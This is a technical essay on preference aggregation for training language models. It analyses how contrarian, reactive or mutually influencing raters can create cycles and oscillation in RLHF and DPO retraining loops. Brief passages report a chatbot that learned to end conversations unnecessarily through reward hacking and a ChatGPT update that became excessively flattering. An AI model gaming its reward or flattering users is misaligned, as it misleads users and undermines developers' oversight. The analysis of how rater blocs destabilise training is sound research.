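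This limit depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which may be too restrictive. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* quotes an earlier study in which Ballinger and colleagues rejected every parametric model they tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Suppose neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart but the outer two differ obviously, so that 55% prefer 1 to 2, 55% prefer 2 to 3, and 90% prefer 1 to 3. Bradley–Terry would predict only 60% for the last pair. With the 90% preference, a reversed bloc that makes 31% of the comparisons produces a symmetric cycle with a = 0.12.

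If we assume only strong stochastic transitivity, the margin can approach ⅙. At that limit, the bloc supplies a third of the comparisons and acts as one of the three raters X, Y and Z.

### Whether the policy would circle

Chen and colleagues' instability condition gives the update strength above which such a cycle destabilizes a retraining loop. With a fixed reference (α = 0) and the Borda-score update, the even mixture is unstable when βλ exceeds √3/a, which is about 48 for a = 1/28. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the threshold is a quarter of that, or about 12.

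| Reference refresh α | Unstable for βλ above: Borda-score update | Unstable for βλ above: Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

The usual DPO setting, β ≈ 10, is below the threshold if the reference is fixed, but well above it if the reference closely follows the policy. In this model, a reversed bloc whose votes never change can therefore create a preference cycle that the training loop turns into oscillation.

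These thresholds hold at the balance point, q ≈ 0.226. Elsewhere the answers' Borda scores differ, so the even mixture is no longer the resting point. The more general condition from the discussion of retraining then applies. With α = 0, λ = 1 and the Borda-score update, it gives:

| Bloc share q | Resting probabilities of 1, 2, 3 at the threshold | Unstable for β above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37%, 45%, 18% | 61 |
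| 22.6% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48 |
| 25% | 30%, 24%, 46% | 46 |

The threshold is slightly lower with a 25% bloc than at the balance point because a larger bloc adds a larger circular remainder. Just above q = 1/6, where the majority cycle first appears, the threshold is in the hundreds. So a bloc can create a majority cycle without making the policy circle at realistic settings.

### Raters who keep to no ranking

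So far, each member of the bloc has followed one ranking on all three pairs, but raters who contradict themselves can create stronger cycles. Suppose the other raters have the same 60%, 60% and 69.2% majorities, and the bloc makes 30% of the comparisons. If the bloc reports the ranking 3, 2, 1, there is no cycle. But if it always votes for 2 over 1 and for 3 over 2, and votes for 1 over 3 in 32% of its comparisons of that pair, then 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each with 58% of the votes, so a = 0.08. The instability threshold at α = 0 then falls to about 22 for the Borda-score update and 5.4 for a Bradley–Terry reward.

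If the bloc always votes round the circle, the upper limit on its size also disappears, and any share above 1/6 creates a cycle, because the bloc now supports answer 1 against 3.

A rater who labels all three pairs in this way obviously contradicts themselves, but a bloc can avoid that by skipping a pair. Suppose its members vote for 2 over 1 and for 3 over 2, but never label the pair 1–3. Each member's labels are then consistent with the ranking 3, 2, 1. If all three pairs have the same number of comparisons and the bloc supplies 48.7% of them on each of its two pairs, every answer beats the next in 69.2% of comparisons. The margin is 0.19, which is more than consistent raters can produce when each judges every pair, even though the bloc supplies only 32.5% of all comparisons. The uniqueness proof and the limits on a therefore apply only when the bloc has the same share of every pair.

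### Mirrored answers calm the loop

Contrarians might instead give the opposite of what an ordinary rater would have answered. If 70% of ordinary raters prefer one answer to another, 30% of this bloc do. Unlike a bloc with one ranking, a mirrored bloc reproduces all the disagreement among the other raters, with every vote reversed. The pool's share becomes

(1 − q)P_ij + q(1 − P_ij) = ½ + (1 − 2q)(P_ij − ½)

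A mirrored bloc multiplies every margin by 1 − 2q. As long as q is below one half, each majority keeps its direction and the Borda order stays the same under any sampling, so the bloc can't create a cycle. If the pool already contains a symmetric cycle, its margin falls from a to (1 − 2q)a, and with a fixed reference the update strength needed for instability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). For a two-to-one cycle and the Borda-score update, this threshold rises from 10.4 to 17.3 with a 20% bloc and to 52 with a 40% bloc. If α = 1, the even mixture remains unstable at any positive margin, so the bloc only slows the circling.

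At q = ½ the margins vanish, and above it the cycle runs the other way.

In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) show that, with this kind of bloc and Bradley–Terry preferences, the number of comparisons needed to identify the best answers grows as 1/(1 − 2q)². A developer facing a 20% bloc therefore needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as without one. If the bloc makes up half the raters, every comparison is a fair coin toss and no amount of data helps. They also consider raters who answer at random, whose votes multiply the margins by 1 − q instead of 1 − 2q. Random raters therefore weaken a cycle too, but less than the same share of contrarian raters would.

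Correcting for such votes would undo their stabilizing effect. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats reversed labels as random flips that occur at a rate ε. Its loss subtracts a weighted copy of the loss with each label reversed, then divides by 1 − 2ε, so that on average it equals the ordinary DPO loss on the unflipped labels. If a developer applied this loss with the right ε to a cyclic pool, it would restore the original margin a, and therefore the lower threshold for oscillation.

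The single factor 1 − 2q applies only if reversed votes are equally common on all pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, using features such as answer length and the gap between the answers' rewards. When these probabilities differ, some margins shrink more than others, so the Borda order can change. But if every flip probability is below one half, each majority keeps its direction, so the flips cannot create or remove a cycle.

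The bloc that always reports 3, 2, 1 avoids this limit because it votes the same way whether the other raters are divided or nearly unanimous. At its balance point, the pool looks as if 68% of the ordinary raters' labels had been flipped on the two close pairs, but only 41% on the outer pair.

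## Raters who vote against whatever the model currently does

Unlike a fixed bloc, which changes the pool once, a reactive bloc changes its votes whenever the model changes. A reactive bloc can therefore make training oscillate by itself, even with only two answers, where a Condorcet cycle is impossible. The thresholds for retraining loops in this section come from calculations for simple cases, not from experiments with language models.

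### Two answers are enough

Suppose that a share p of the ordinary raters, at least half of them, prefer answer A to answer B. The bloc supplies a share q of the comparisons and always votes against the answer the model currently favours. In each round the developer collects fresh labels, discards the old ones and trains the model to favour whichever answer won. Answer A's share of the labels is then

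- (1 − q)p if the model favours A
- (1 − q)p + q if the model favours B

The second share is always above one half, so A regains the lead after losing it. The first share is below one half when q exceeds (2p − 1) / (2p). Above this threshold, which is the same for a fixed bloc, a reactive bloc makes the winner alternate every round, whereas a fixed bloc makes B win permanently.

With p = 0.6, the threshold is 16.7%. If the bloc supplies 25% of the comparisons while the model favours A, A gets 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the labels and loses. In the next round the bloc supports A, whose share rises to 70%. The ordinary raters' votes don't change between rounds. If those raters are evenly divided, a reactive bloc of any size is enough.

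### Keeping the old labels

Many developers add new labels to their old ones. Suppose the developer in this example keeps every label, collects the same number in each round, and leaves the current favourite in place after a tie.

| Round | Model's favourite | A's share of new labels | A's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 45% | 45.0% |
| 2 | B | 70% | 57.5% |
| 3 | A | 45% | 53.3% |
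| 4 | A | 45% | 51.3% |
| 5 | A | 45% | 50.0% |
| 6 | A | 45% | 49.2% |
| 7 | B | 70% | 52.1% |

Each round with B in the lead adds 20 points to A's side, and four rounds with A in the lead remove them. The pattern therefore repeats every five rounds, and A leads in 80% of them. The lead keeps switching between A and B, but the margin shrinks because each new round is a smaller part of the total. By round 52, A's share of all labels peaks at only 50.3%.

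Whether users would notice depends on how sharply the policy responds. With a Bradley–Terry reward, β = 10 and an even reference, A's 57.5% after two rounds gives the policy a 95% probability of choosing A, while the 50.3% after round 52 gives only 53%.

### A policy that mixes its answers

The bloc may also react gradually. Let π be the probability that the policy gives answer A, and suppose that the bloc votes against A as often as the policy produces it. A bloc that sees A 70% of the time votes for B in 70% of its comparisons. If the ordinary raters are evenly split, A's share of the labels is

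P = (1 − q)/2 + q(1 − π) = ½ − q(π − ½)

With fresh labels and a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward gap between A and B is the log-odds of P. If the reference is fixed and even, the new policy's log-odds are β times that gap:

log(π_next / (1 − π_next)) = β × log(P / (1 − P))

Close to one half, log-odds are about four times the distance from one half. This factor appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

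π_next − ½ ≈ −βq(π − ½)

Because of the minus sign, the policy crosses the even split in every round. The swings die out if βq is below 1, but if it is above 1, small swings grow into a permanent two-round oscillation. With β = 10, about the usual setting for DPO, this happens when the bloc's share exceeds 10%.

| Bloc share q, with β = 10 | Long-run probability of answer A |
|---|---|
| 8% | settles at 50% |
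| 12% | alternates between 83% and 17% |
| 15% | alternates between 93% and 7% |
| 25% | alternates between 99.4% and 0.6% |

A clear majority among the ordinary raters makes oscillation harder. If 60% of them prefer A, the threshold at β = 10 rises from 10% to about 16%.

Updating the reference also makes training more stable here, although it makes a Condorcet cycle less stable. With reference refresh α, each round multiplies a small deviation by α − βq, so oscillation requires βq to exceed 1 + α. At α = 0.9 and β = 10, the bloc needs more than 19% of the comparisons to cause oscillation. The reference pulls the policy towards its last position, while the bloc pushes it the opposite way, so the two effects partly cancel. In a Condorcet cycle they act at right angles and can't cancel.

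Other raters, the conformists, may favour whatever they have seen most often. If they supply a share c of the comparisons and their reaction is proportional, like the bloc's, the condition with a fixed reference becomes β(q − c) > 1. An equal number of conformists therefore cancels the bloc's effect.

### Retraining on data that react

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in general. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant will default may charge them more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it would return the same model.

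In the two-answer loop where the model always favours the winner, once q passes the threshold there is no model that another round of training would leave unchanged, because whichever answer the model favours, the next labels favour the other. A policy that can mix its answers always has a point that training would leave unchanged, but if βq is above 1, training amplifies any small deviation from it.

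Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The bloc that always opposes the model's favourite answer violates the last condition, because its votes jump from one answer to the other when the lead changes. Wolf and colleagues apply the same theorem to repeated RLHF and conclude that it does not guarantee convergence there.

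Training on older data as well as new data can help the models converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, train each new model on the average of the last two datasets. Their condition for convergence limits the strength of the data's reaction to the model, divided by the curvature of the loss. With only the newest data, this ratio must be below 1, and they construct cases above 1 that never settle. Averaging doesn't change which models are stable, but it raises the limit to about 1.155 when the models' data distributions stay close to a common baseline.

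The gain is larger in the mixing policy's loop. Averaging the last two rounds of labels gives

π_next − ½ ≈ −(βq/2) × [(π − ½) + (π_previous − ½)]

and the even split stays stable until βq reaches 2. With β = 10, the bloc then needs 20% of the comparisons instead of 10%. If the developer keeps all labels with equal weight, the policy settles at any βq. The lead changes for ever in the earlier table because the bloc there reacts fully to even the smallest lead.

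Keeping old labels has a cost, since it also slows the model's response when ordinary raters really do change their minds.

### Contrarians in models of opinion

Physicists have studied similar reactions in models where people hold one of two opinions and repeatedly reconsider it. These models have no reward model or policy, but they show which features of a contrarian reaction produce oscillation.

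Galam, in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, divides people into random groups of three. Everyone adopts the majority opinion in their group, and then a share a of them switch to the opposite opinion. If p is the share holding opinion A and M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) is its share after the discussions, the next value is

p_next = (1 − a)M + a(1 − M)

When the contrarian share is below one sixth, a stable majority survives. With 10% contrarians, for example, opinion settles at 85% to 15%. Between one sixth and five sixths, opinion settles at an even split. Individuals keep switching, but they switch in both directions, so the totals don't oscillate. The majority alternates only if the contrarian share is above five sixths.

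The result changes when contrarians respond to a published poll. In Borghesi and Galam (2006), in *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming*, only supporters of the leading opinion switch sides. If d is A's share minus one half, the combined update is

d_next = (1 − a)(1.5d − 2d³) − (a/2) × sign(d)

Here sign(d) is 1 if A leads and −1 if B leads. The discussions enlarge a small lead, and the contrarians then subtract from it.

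- Below a = 1/9, the outcome depends on the starting point. With 5% contrarians, an opinion that starts more than about 6 points above one half keeps its majority and ends near 94%. If the start is closer than that, the shares move chaotically within 2.5 points of an even split.
- Between 1/9 and about 0.301, only the chaotic behaviour remains.
- Above about 0.301, the majority alternates every round. At a = 0.4, for example, A's share alternates between about 61% and 39%.

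The contrarians follow a rule much like the reactive bloc's, but the movement can be irregular because people carry their opinions into the next round. When the model is repeatedly retrained on fresh labels, only the identity of the current favourite carries over, so the lead alternates regularly.

Contrarians may also give up when nearly everyone disagrees with them. Bagnoli and Rechtman (2013), in *Topological bifurcations in a model society of reasonable contrarians*, give each person a set of neighbours, a share h of whom hold opinion 1. All people update at once, and each adopts opinion 1 with probability

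1 / (1 + e^(−2J(2h − 1)))

A negative J makes people oppose the local majority, and a larger |J| makes them do so more consistently. But if more than 90% of a person's neighbours agree, the person joins them with 80% probability.

When everyone is such a contrarian and has 20 randomly chosen neighbours, the average opinion stays at one half until |J| reaches about 1.05. It then alternates between two values, and chaos first appears at about 2.55. If people instead stand in a line and see only their nearest neighbours, their individual changes don't synchronise and the average stays near one half.

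Bagnoli and Rechtman (2015), in *Bifurcations in models of a society of reasonable contrarians and conformists*, add people who follow the local majority. With |J| = 5 and 20 random neighbours, the results are:

| Share of conformists | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Above 67.6% | a stable majority |
| 32.5% to 67.6% | an even split |
| 6.7% to 32.5% | alternates between two values |
| Below 6.7% | mostly chaotic |

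Contrarians must therefore make up more than two thirds of the population before the average oscillates. With very large neighbourhoods, the paper's formula becomes |J| × (contrarian share − conformist share) > 1, which has the same form as β(q − c) > 1 for the mixing policy. A much smaller contrarian bloc is enough in the retraining loop because the ordinary raters there don't follow the model, so they don't counteract the bloc.

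Late information can also cause oscillation. In Touboul (2014), in *The hipster effect*, people change between two styles at random times. Conformists are more likely to switch to the style that was popular a time τ ago, and anticonformists to the other one. If z is the difference between the two styles' shares and q is the share of anticonformists, then

dz/dt = −2[z(t) + (2q − 1) × tanh(g × z(t − τ))]

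where g measures how strongly people respond to the trend. Without a delay, an anticonformist majority keeps the styles evenly mixed. With a delay, the anticonformists continue moving to the rarer style after it has become the common one, and then all move back. This requires (2q − 1)g to be above 1 and a long enough delay. When (2q − 1)g is 2, the delay must exceed about 0.6 of the average time between a person's switches in a balanced population.

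The retraining loop already contains a delay, because raters respond to the model from one round and affect the model in the next. If the bloc that always opposes the favourite hears about changes one round late, each answer leads for two rounds and the full cycle takes four rounds. Touboul also finds that oscillation needs no delay if the two groups influence each other unequally, for example if the conformists follow the anticonformists while the anticonformists strongly oppose the conformists.

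### Voters who respond to the last result

Raters can react to the model without being contrarian. A rater who wants a particular answer to win may report a different ranking after seeing the current result, even though their true preferences haven't changed. Research on iterative voting covers this behaviour, and its results for the Borda rule are especially relevant because a reward model ranks answers by Borda score.

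*Convergence of Iterative Voting* (Lev and Rosenschein, 2012) studies elections in which voters change their ballots one at a time. Each voter sees the current scores and reports the ranking that gives them the best immediate result. Under the Borda rule, this process can cycle forever with two voters and four candidates, for example when voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D and voter 2's is C, D, B, A.

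| Step | Voter 1 reports | Voter 2 reports | Points for A, B, C, D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | C, D, B, A | 3, 3, 4, 2 | C |
| 2 | B, A, D, C | C, D, B, A | 2, 4, 3, 3 | B |
| 3 | B, A, D, C | D, C, A, B | 3, 3, 2, 4 | D |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | D, C, A, B | 4, 2, 3, 3 | A |

Voter 1 prefers B to C, so the first change helps them. Voter 2 then makes D win instead of B. In response, voter 1 returns to their true ranking, and then voter 2 does too, which restores the first step. No ties occur, so the cycle doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule. The true preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, since both voters prefer C to D and they disagree about every other pair.

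*Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules* (Lev and Rosenschein, 2016) extends the result to every rule that gives points for positions in a ranking. When voters change their ballots one at a time and a fixed order breaks ties, only two of these rules always settle: plurality, where each voter names one favourite, and veto, where each voter names one candidate to reject. Even plurality can fail to settle if voters change their ballots simultaneously, which is closer to a round of retraining.

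But such failures may be rare in large groups. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies plurality elections in which all voters see a poll and respond at once. Each voter assumes that every other ballot has a small chance of changing, and picks the vote that helps most in the most likely situations where one vote matters. If voters start truthfully and the second-placed candidate leads every lower one by at least four votes, everyone votes for whichever of the top two they prefer after one poll, and the result is stable. When voters' preferences are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the chance that this doesn't happen shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of voters.

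Polls in close contests can cycle. In one example with six voters and three candidates, the poll goes from 2–2–2 to 1–4–1, then to 3–2–1 for two rounds, and back to 2–2–2. With larger electorates, Weigel and colleagues construct cycles of any odd length from three rounds up. Their five-round example has 27 voters.

These voters know the current totals, while a paid labeller usually sees only two unlabelled answers. To respond the same way, labellers would have to learn what the latest model does and coordinate their votes, or at least recognise its answers.

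### How reactive is real feedback?

Users of a deployed model know its behaviour and can tire of a phrase or tone as it becomes common, so their ratings may depend on the current policy in a way that a paid labeller's blind comparisons do not. These users aren't necessarily contrarian, because they might instead get used to a style and come to prefer it, which would make them conformists in the calculation above.

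An experiment with live users found no reversal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to produce answers that users would mark with a "Love" reaction. They randomly assigned users to the original model or to one of two versions trained with a moderate or a high weight on these reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. A higher weight produced more Love reactions, in line with the reward model's predictions. A large group of contrarian raters would have worked against this increase. The version with the high weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, but this was reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to raise its score.

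The test compared versions that ran at the same time, so it could have missed users who grew tired of a style over several months. It also counted only positive reactions. To detect raters who vote against whatever the model currently does, a developer would need to follow the same users and check whether they rated a style lower after the model adopted it.

Raters can seem to vote against whatever the model currently does even if nobody changes their mind, because dissatisfied users may respond more often. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a warm tone and 40% a cool one, and that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to leave a rating. While the model is warm, the 40% who prefer a cool tone count double, so only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43% of the ratings favour warmth. After the model becomes cool, the 60% who prefer a warm tone count double, and 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 75% of the ratings favour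 warmth. A developer who followed the majority of ratings would switch back and forth indefinitely. With this difference in response rates, the switching occurs whenever the share of users who prefer warmth is between one third and two thirds.

Side-by-side comparisons reduce this problem because a rater who sees both tones can choose either one, regardless of what the deployed model does. Some of the problem remains if dissatisfied users are more willing to take part.

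### ChatGPT's changes of tone in 2025

ChatGPT became more flattering, then cooler and then warmer again during 2025, which resembles the oscillation that raters would cause by voting against the model's current behavior. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. After widespread complaints, the company began to withdraw the update three days later. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. Many users found the new model cold, so OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. In November it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default.

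User ratings contributed to the first change. OpenAI said in May that the April update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Tests with a small group of users before the release had also looked positive. These ratings encouraged flattery, whereas a reactive bloc would have opposed it as it became more common.

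OpenAI's staff made the later changes. In April they removed the flattery by restoring an earlier model, without training on new ratings. The cooler tone of GPT-5 came with a new model and a deliberate effort to reduce flattery, and the company then decided to make it warmer in response to complaints. The complaints about flattery in April and coldness in August could have come from two different groups with fixed tastes, each speaking up when the model didn't suit it.

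The episode is therefore weak evidence for reactive raters, but it shows another way feedback can cause reversals. A company that responds to whichever users are currently unhappy can change direction repeatedly, even if the ratings used in training always favour the same tone.

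## Raters who influence one another

Raters may also influence each other. They may read the same guidelines, discuss hard cases or see how colleagues answered, and their preferences can then keep changing even if the model being trained stays the same. This matters for training if their pooled preferences change too. In the main published model of such influence, every rater in a group can oscillate while the pooled preferences stay constant.

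### Rankings on a network

In the model Boudourides published in April 2026, each person ranks the options, possibly with ties, and gives a weight to everyone they listen to, with the weights adding up to 1. In each round, each person converts the rankings they hear into Borda points, averages the points for each option using the weights, and sorts the options by that average to get a target ranking.

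In the full-jump version, people adopt their target at once. In the single-step version, they make one small change towards it, either merging two neighbouring places into a tie or splitting a tie in two. Some people never change their ranking, and the contrarian camps are two groups of them with exactly opposite rankings.

Counting ties, there are only 13 possible rankings of three options and 75 of four, and the rule is deterministic. The group must therefore eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same sequence from then on. It may settle in one state or cycle through several.

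Boudourides proves that such a cycle can continue for ever without camps, in a ring where each person listens only to the one before them. Suppose k rankings form a circle in which each is one small change from the next, and the number of people in the ring is a multiple of k. If neighbours in the ring start with neighbouring rankings from the circle, everyone copies their predecessor in every round, so the rankings move round the ring and each person returns to their first ranking after k rounds. With three options, 12 rankings can form such a circle, in which the six without ties alternate with six that contain one tie.

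With full jumps the rankings needn't be neighbours, so raters X, Y and Z from the original Condorcet cycle are enough to make individual rankings oscillate. In each round X adopts Z's ranking, Y adopts X's and Z adopts Y's, so after three rounds all three have their original rankings again. But the pool contains one copy of each ranking in every round, so the majorities form the same two-to-one cycle and the reward model doesn't change.

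### Two raters between opposed camps

The construction with contrarian camps has two options, A and B, and two raters who can change their minds, U and V. Each gives the other a weight of 1 − ε. U gives the remaining ε to a camp that always ranks A first, and V gives it to a camp that always ranks B first. Boudourides proves that if U starts out preferring A and V starts out preferring B, they oscillate with a period of two rounds for any ε between 0 and ½.

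The table shows full jumps with ε = 0.2. In round 0, U weights V's vote for B at 0.8 and the camp's vote for A at 0.2, so B wins and U switches.

| Round | U prefers | V prefers | Points U hears for A and B | Points V hears for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1 | B | A | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | A | B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |

If U and V can move only one step per round, both become indifferent before they can reverse their preferences. U then hears 0.6 points for A and 0.4 for B, because V's tie adds equally to both options and the camp determines which scores higher. V hears 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Each returns to their first preference, and the two alternate between disagreement and indifference.

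Neither version makes the pooled vote oscillate. With full jumps, one rater always prefers A and the other B. With single steps, both are sometimes indifferent, but if indifferent raters choose at random, A still gets half of the votes on average. The same holds for two equally large camps. Boudourides also places U and V in a network of eight people, where two more raters also oscillate. Working through that example shows that these two always take opposite sides as well, so A's share of the pooled vote settles at a constant value.

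The pooled labels would shift if the raters supplied different numbers of comparisons. If U labelled three times as many pairs as V, A's share of their labels would alternate between 75% and 25% with full jumps, and between 75% and 50% with single steps.

### Do the camps force the oscillation?

Boudourides describes these oscillations as forced by the camps. Another theorem in the paper would justify the word "forced", because it states that a group with no resting point oscillates from every starting position. That theorem doesn't apply to U and V, which have two resting points. If both prefer A, U hears only votes for A, while V hears 0.8 points for A and 0.2 for B, so neither changes. The same holds if both prefer B. The construction therefore shows only that some starting positions lead to oscillation. It also doesn't involve a Condorcet cycle, because there are only two options.

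U and V can each prefer A, prefer B or be indifferent, which makes nine starting positions. Following each of them gives these counts:

| | Starts that oscillate without camps (ε = 0) | Starts that oscillate with camps (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full jumps | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Single steps | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The camps slightly reduce the number of starting points that lead to oscillation. With full jumps and no camps, U and V copy each other, so if they start with different opinions, they swap them forever.

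With single steps, the camps sustain the oscillation in Boudourides's example. Without the camps, U and V start in disagreement, become indifferent and stay indifferent. Any positive ε breaks that tie in opposite directions for U and V, which returns them to disagreement. The camps must be on opposite sides, because two camps that both favoured A would lead U and V to agree on A. The camps also end a different oscillation, which starts when U prefers A and V is indifferent. Without camps, U and V would swap positions forever, but with them both end up preferring A.

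Larger camps stop the oscillation. When ε exceeds ½, U always follows the camp for A and V the camp for B, so they disagree permanently. The oscillation also stops if U and V each give enough weight to their own previous ranking. It continues only while this weight and ε add up to less than ½, so at ε = 0.2 it stops once the weight exceeds 30%.

The oscillation also depends on turning the averaged points back into a ranking, which makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one. If U and V instead kept the averages and passed those on, U's points for A would run 1, 0.20, 0.84, 0.33, 0.74 and so on, settling at 0.56. The camps would damp the swings, multiplying their size by 1 − ε each round.

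Computer scientists use this kind of averaging on purpose. In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation*, van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues (2026) develop gossip algorithms for finding a Borda consensus when no single computer holds all the rankings. In a basic gossip algorithm, two members at a time replace their numbers with the average of the two. This leaves the group's total unchanged and brings the numbers closer together, so they converge on the group average.

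### One rater at a time

In all these oscillations, everyone updates at the same moment. If U and V take turns instead, their oscillation ends. With full jumps, whoever moves first adopts the other's opinion, and they agree from then on. With single steps, agreement may take a few more turns, but they reach it whatever the order, provided that both keep getting turns.

Boudourides similarly expects, but without proof, that one-at-a-time updating usually settles for the model in general, though it may take a long time and some groups may never settle. A proof would need a quantity that falls at every update, and Boudourides leaves finding one as an open problem except in special symmetric cases.

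A ring of raters shows why opinions aren't guaranteed to settle for every order of turns. Suppose three raters in a ring hold the opinions A, B and B, and each copies the one before. If the second rater moves first and then the first, the opinions become B, A and B, the same pattern shifted by one place. Someone who chose the order of turns could keep the pattern moving forever. If the next rater to move is picked at random, the three eventually agree.

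Real annotation lies between these two extremes. Raters who label in weekly batches and meet after each batch change their views at roughly the same time, whereas raters who talk to colleagues at different times don't.

### When the pool moves as well

Influence can make the pool oscillate if many raters follow one person. Suppose nine annotators follow their team leader, and the leader follows the majority of the nine. The leader starts by preferring A and the others by preferring B. After one round, the leader switches to B and the nine switch to A, and after another they all switch back. A's share of the pool alternates between 10% and 90%, even though none of the raters is a contrarian. If a developer retrained on fresh labels after each round, the winner would switch every time.

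A classical theorem limits such oscillations when influence is symmetric, meaning that each person affects another as strongly as the other affects them. If everyone adopts the most popular opinion among the people they listen to in each round, the group always ends up either at rest or alternating between two states, regardless of the number of opinions. Goles and Olivos and, independently, Poljak and Sůra proved this in the early 1980s (Gärtner and Zehmakan, 2017, *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*).

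*Local Certification of Majority Dynamics* (2023) gives a short proof for two opinions. It counts, across all pairs of neighbours, how often each person's new opinion disagrees with the other's previous one. Because listening is mutual, the preceding round's count also equals the number of disagreements between people's opinions from two rounds ago and their neighbours' opinions from one round ago. Everyone's new opinion is the one that disagrees with as few of those neighbours' opinions as possible, so the count can't rise, and it falls unless everyone repeats their opinion from two rounds ago. The count can't fall for ever, so the pattern must eventually start. The number of rounds before it does is at most the number of connections, which is nine for the team with a leader.

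Rings of copiers can have longer periods because influence there runs in one direction only. Opposition between raters breaks the theorem too. Suppose U copies V, while V always takes the opposite side from U. If both start with A, the pair goes through these states:

| Round | U prefers | V prefers | A's share of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 100% |
| 1 | A | B | 50% |
| 2 | B | B | 0% |
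| 3 | B | A | 50% |
| 4 | A | A | 100% |

Oscillation is unavoidable here because no state satisfies both raters. They never settle, wherever they start, even if they take turns. The pooled ratings change with them. V resembles a reactive bloc, but opposes the other rater instead of the model.

Haslegrave and Cannings (2016), in *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist*, study larger groups with one nonconformist. Everyone else adopts an opinion if enough of their neighbours hold it. If the nonconformist does the reverse and doesn't count their own opinion, the group's opinions can repeat every 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 10 rounds, but with no other period. If the nonconformist can follow any rule, any period is possible in a suitable network. A single person has less effect when everyone hears everyone else. They cite an earlier proof that only periods of 1, 2 and 4 are possible in that case, and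 that 4 occurs only if followers and opponents are equally numerous.

### When everyone follows the same average

The developer could instead show all annotators the same summary of the pool, such as each answer's average Borda score. If they adopt the ranking it implies, the free raters always settle, even with opposed camps and simultaneous full jumps. This follows from a short calculation that is not in Boudourides's paper.

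Let g be the list of the answers' average Borda points among the free raters, c the same list for the camps, and q the camps' share of the pool, which is below 1. All raters hear

s = (1 − q)g + qc

and every free rater adopts the ranking that sorts the answers by s. Call the free raters' new average g′. Write ⟨x, y⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries and |x|² for ⟨x, x⟩, and define

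F(g) = ½(1 − q)|g|² + q⟨c, g⟩

Substituting g′ and rearranging gives

F(g′) − F(g) = ⟨s, g′ − g⟩ + ½(1 − q)|g′ − g|²

The first term on the right can't be negative. The new ranking gives the most points to the answer with the highest s, the next most to the second, and so on, and no other assignment of the points makes ⟨s, g⟩ larger. The second term is positive whenever g changes, so F rises at every change. After one round all the free raters hold the same ranking, and there are finitely many rankings, so F can't keep rising and the changes must stop.

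Suppose the free raters all rank three answers 1, 2, 3 and a camp with 40% of the pool ranks them 2, 3, 1. The pooled points are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so the free raters move to 2, 1, 3, and F rises from 2.3 to 3.1. The pooled points become 0.6, 2.0 and 0.4, which give the same order, so the process ends. Two opposed camps of equal size cancel out, because together they add the same number of points to every answer. If U and V both followed the pooled average, they would become indifferent after one round and stay that way.

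Following the pool also removes Condorcet cycles among the free raters. When 45% of raters think like X, 35% like Y and 20% like Z, answers 1, 2 and 3 average 1.10, 1.15 and 0.75 Borda points. After one round, everyone ranks the answers 2, 1, 3. Nobody held this ranking before, and 65% originally preferred answer 1 to answer 2. A shared average can therefore make the pool stable but less accurate as a record of what the raters first thought.

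A theorem by Pelant, Poljak and Turzík (1987), in *Limit behaviour of trajectories involving subgradients of convex functions*, explains why U and V can oscillate while followers of a pooled average settle. It applies to groups whose members hold lists of numbers as opinions, and it covers rules that assign points by rank, such as Borda's. If influence is symmetric, the group comes to rest or alternates between two states. If the table of influence weights is also positive definite, the group always comes to rest. For two people who listen only to themselves and each other, positive definite means that each gives their own opinion more weight than the other's. U and V give their own opinions no weight, so the guarantee of coming to rest doesn't cover them. A pooled average pulls all the free raters towards their own common position, which has the same stabilising effect as trusting one's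 own opinion.

The function F doesn't show whether single steps settle when there are three or more options, because a shortest route to the target may pass through a tie between two options that are already in the right order, and F can fall along the way. With only two options, single steps always settle, because everyone moves towards the same option, which strengthens its lead in the next round.

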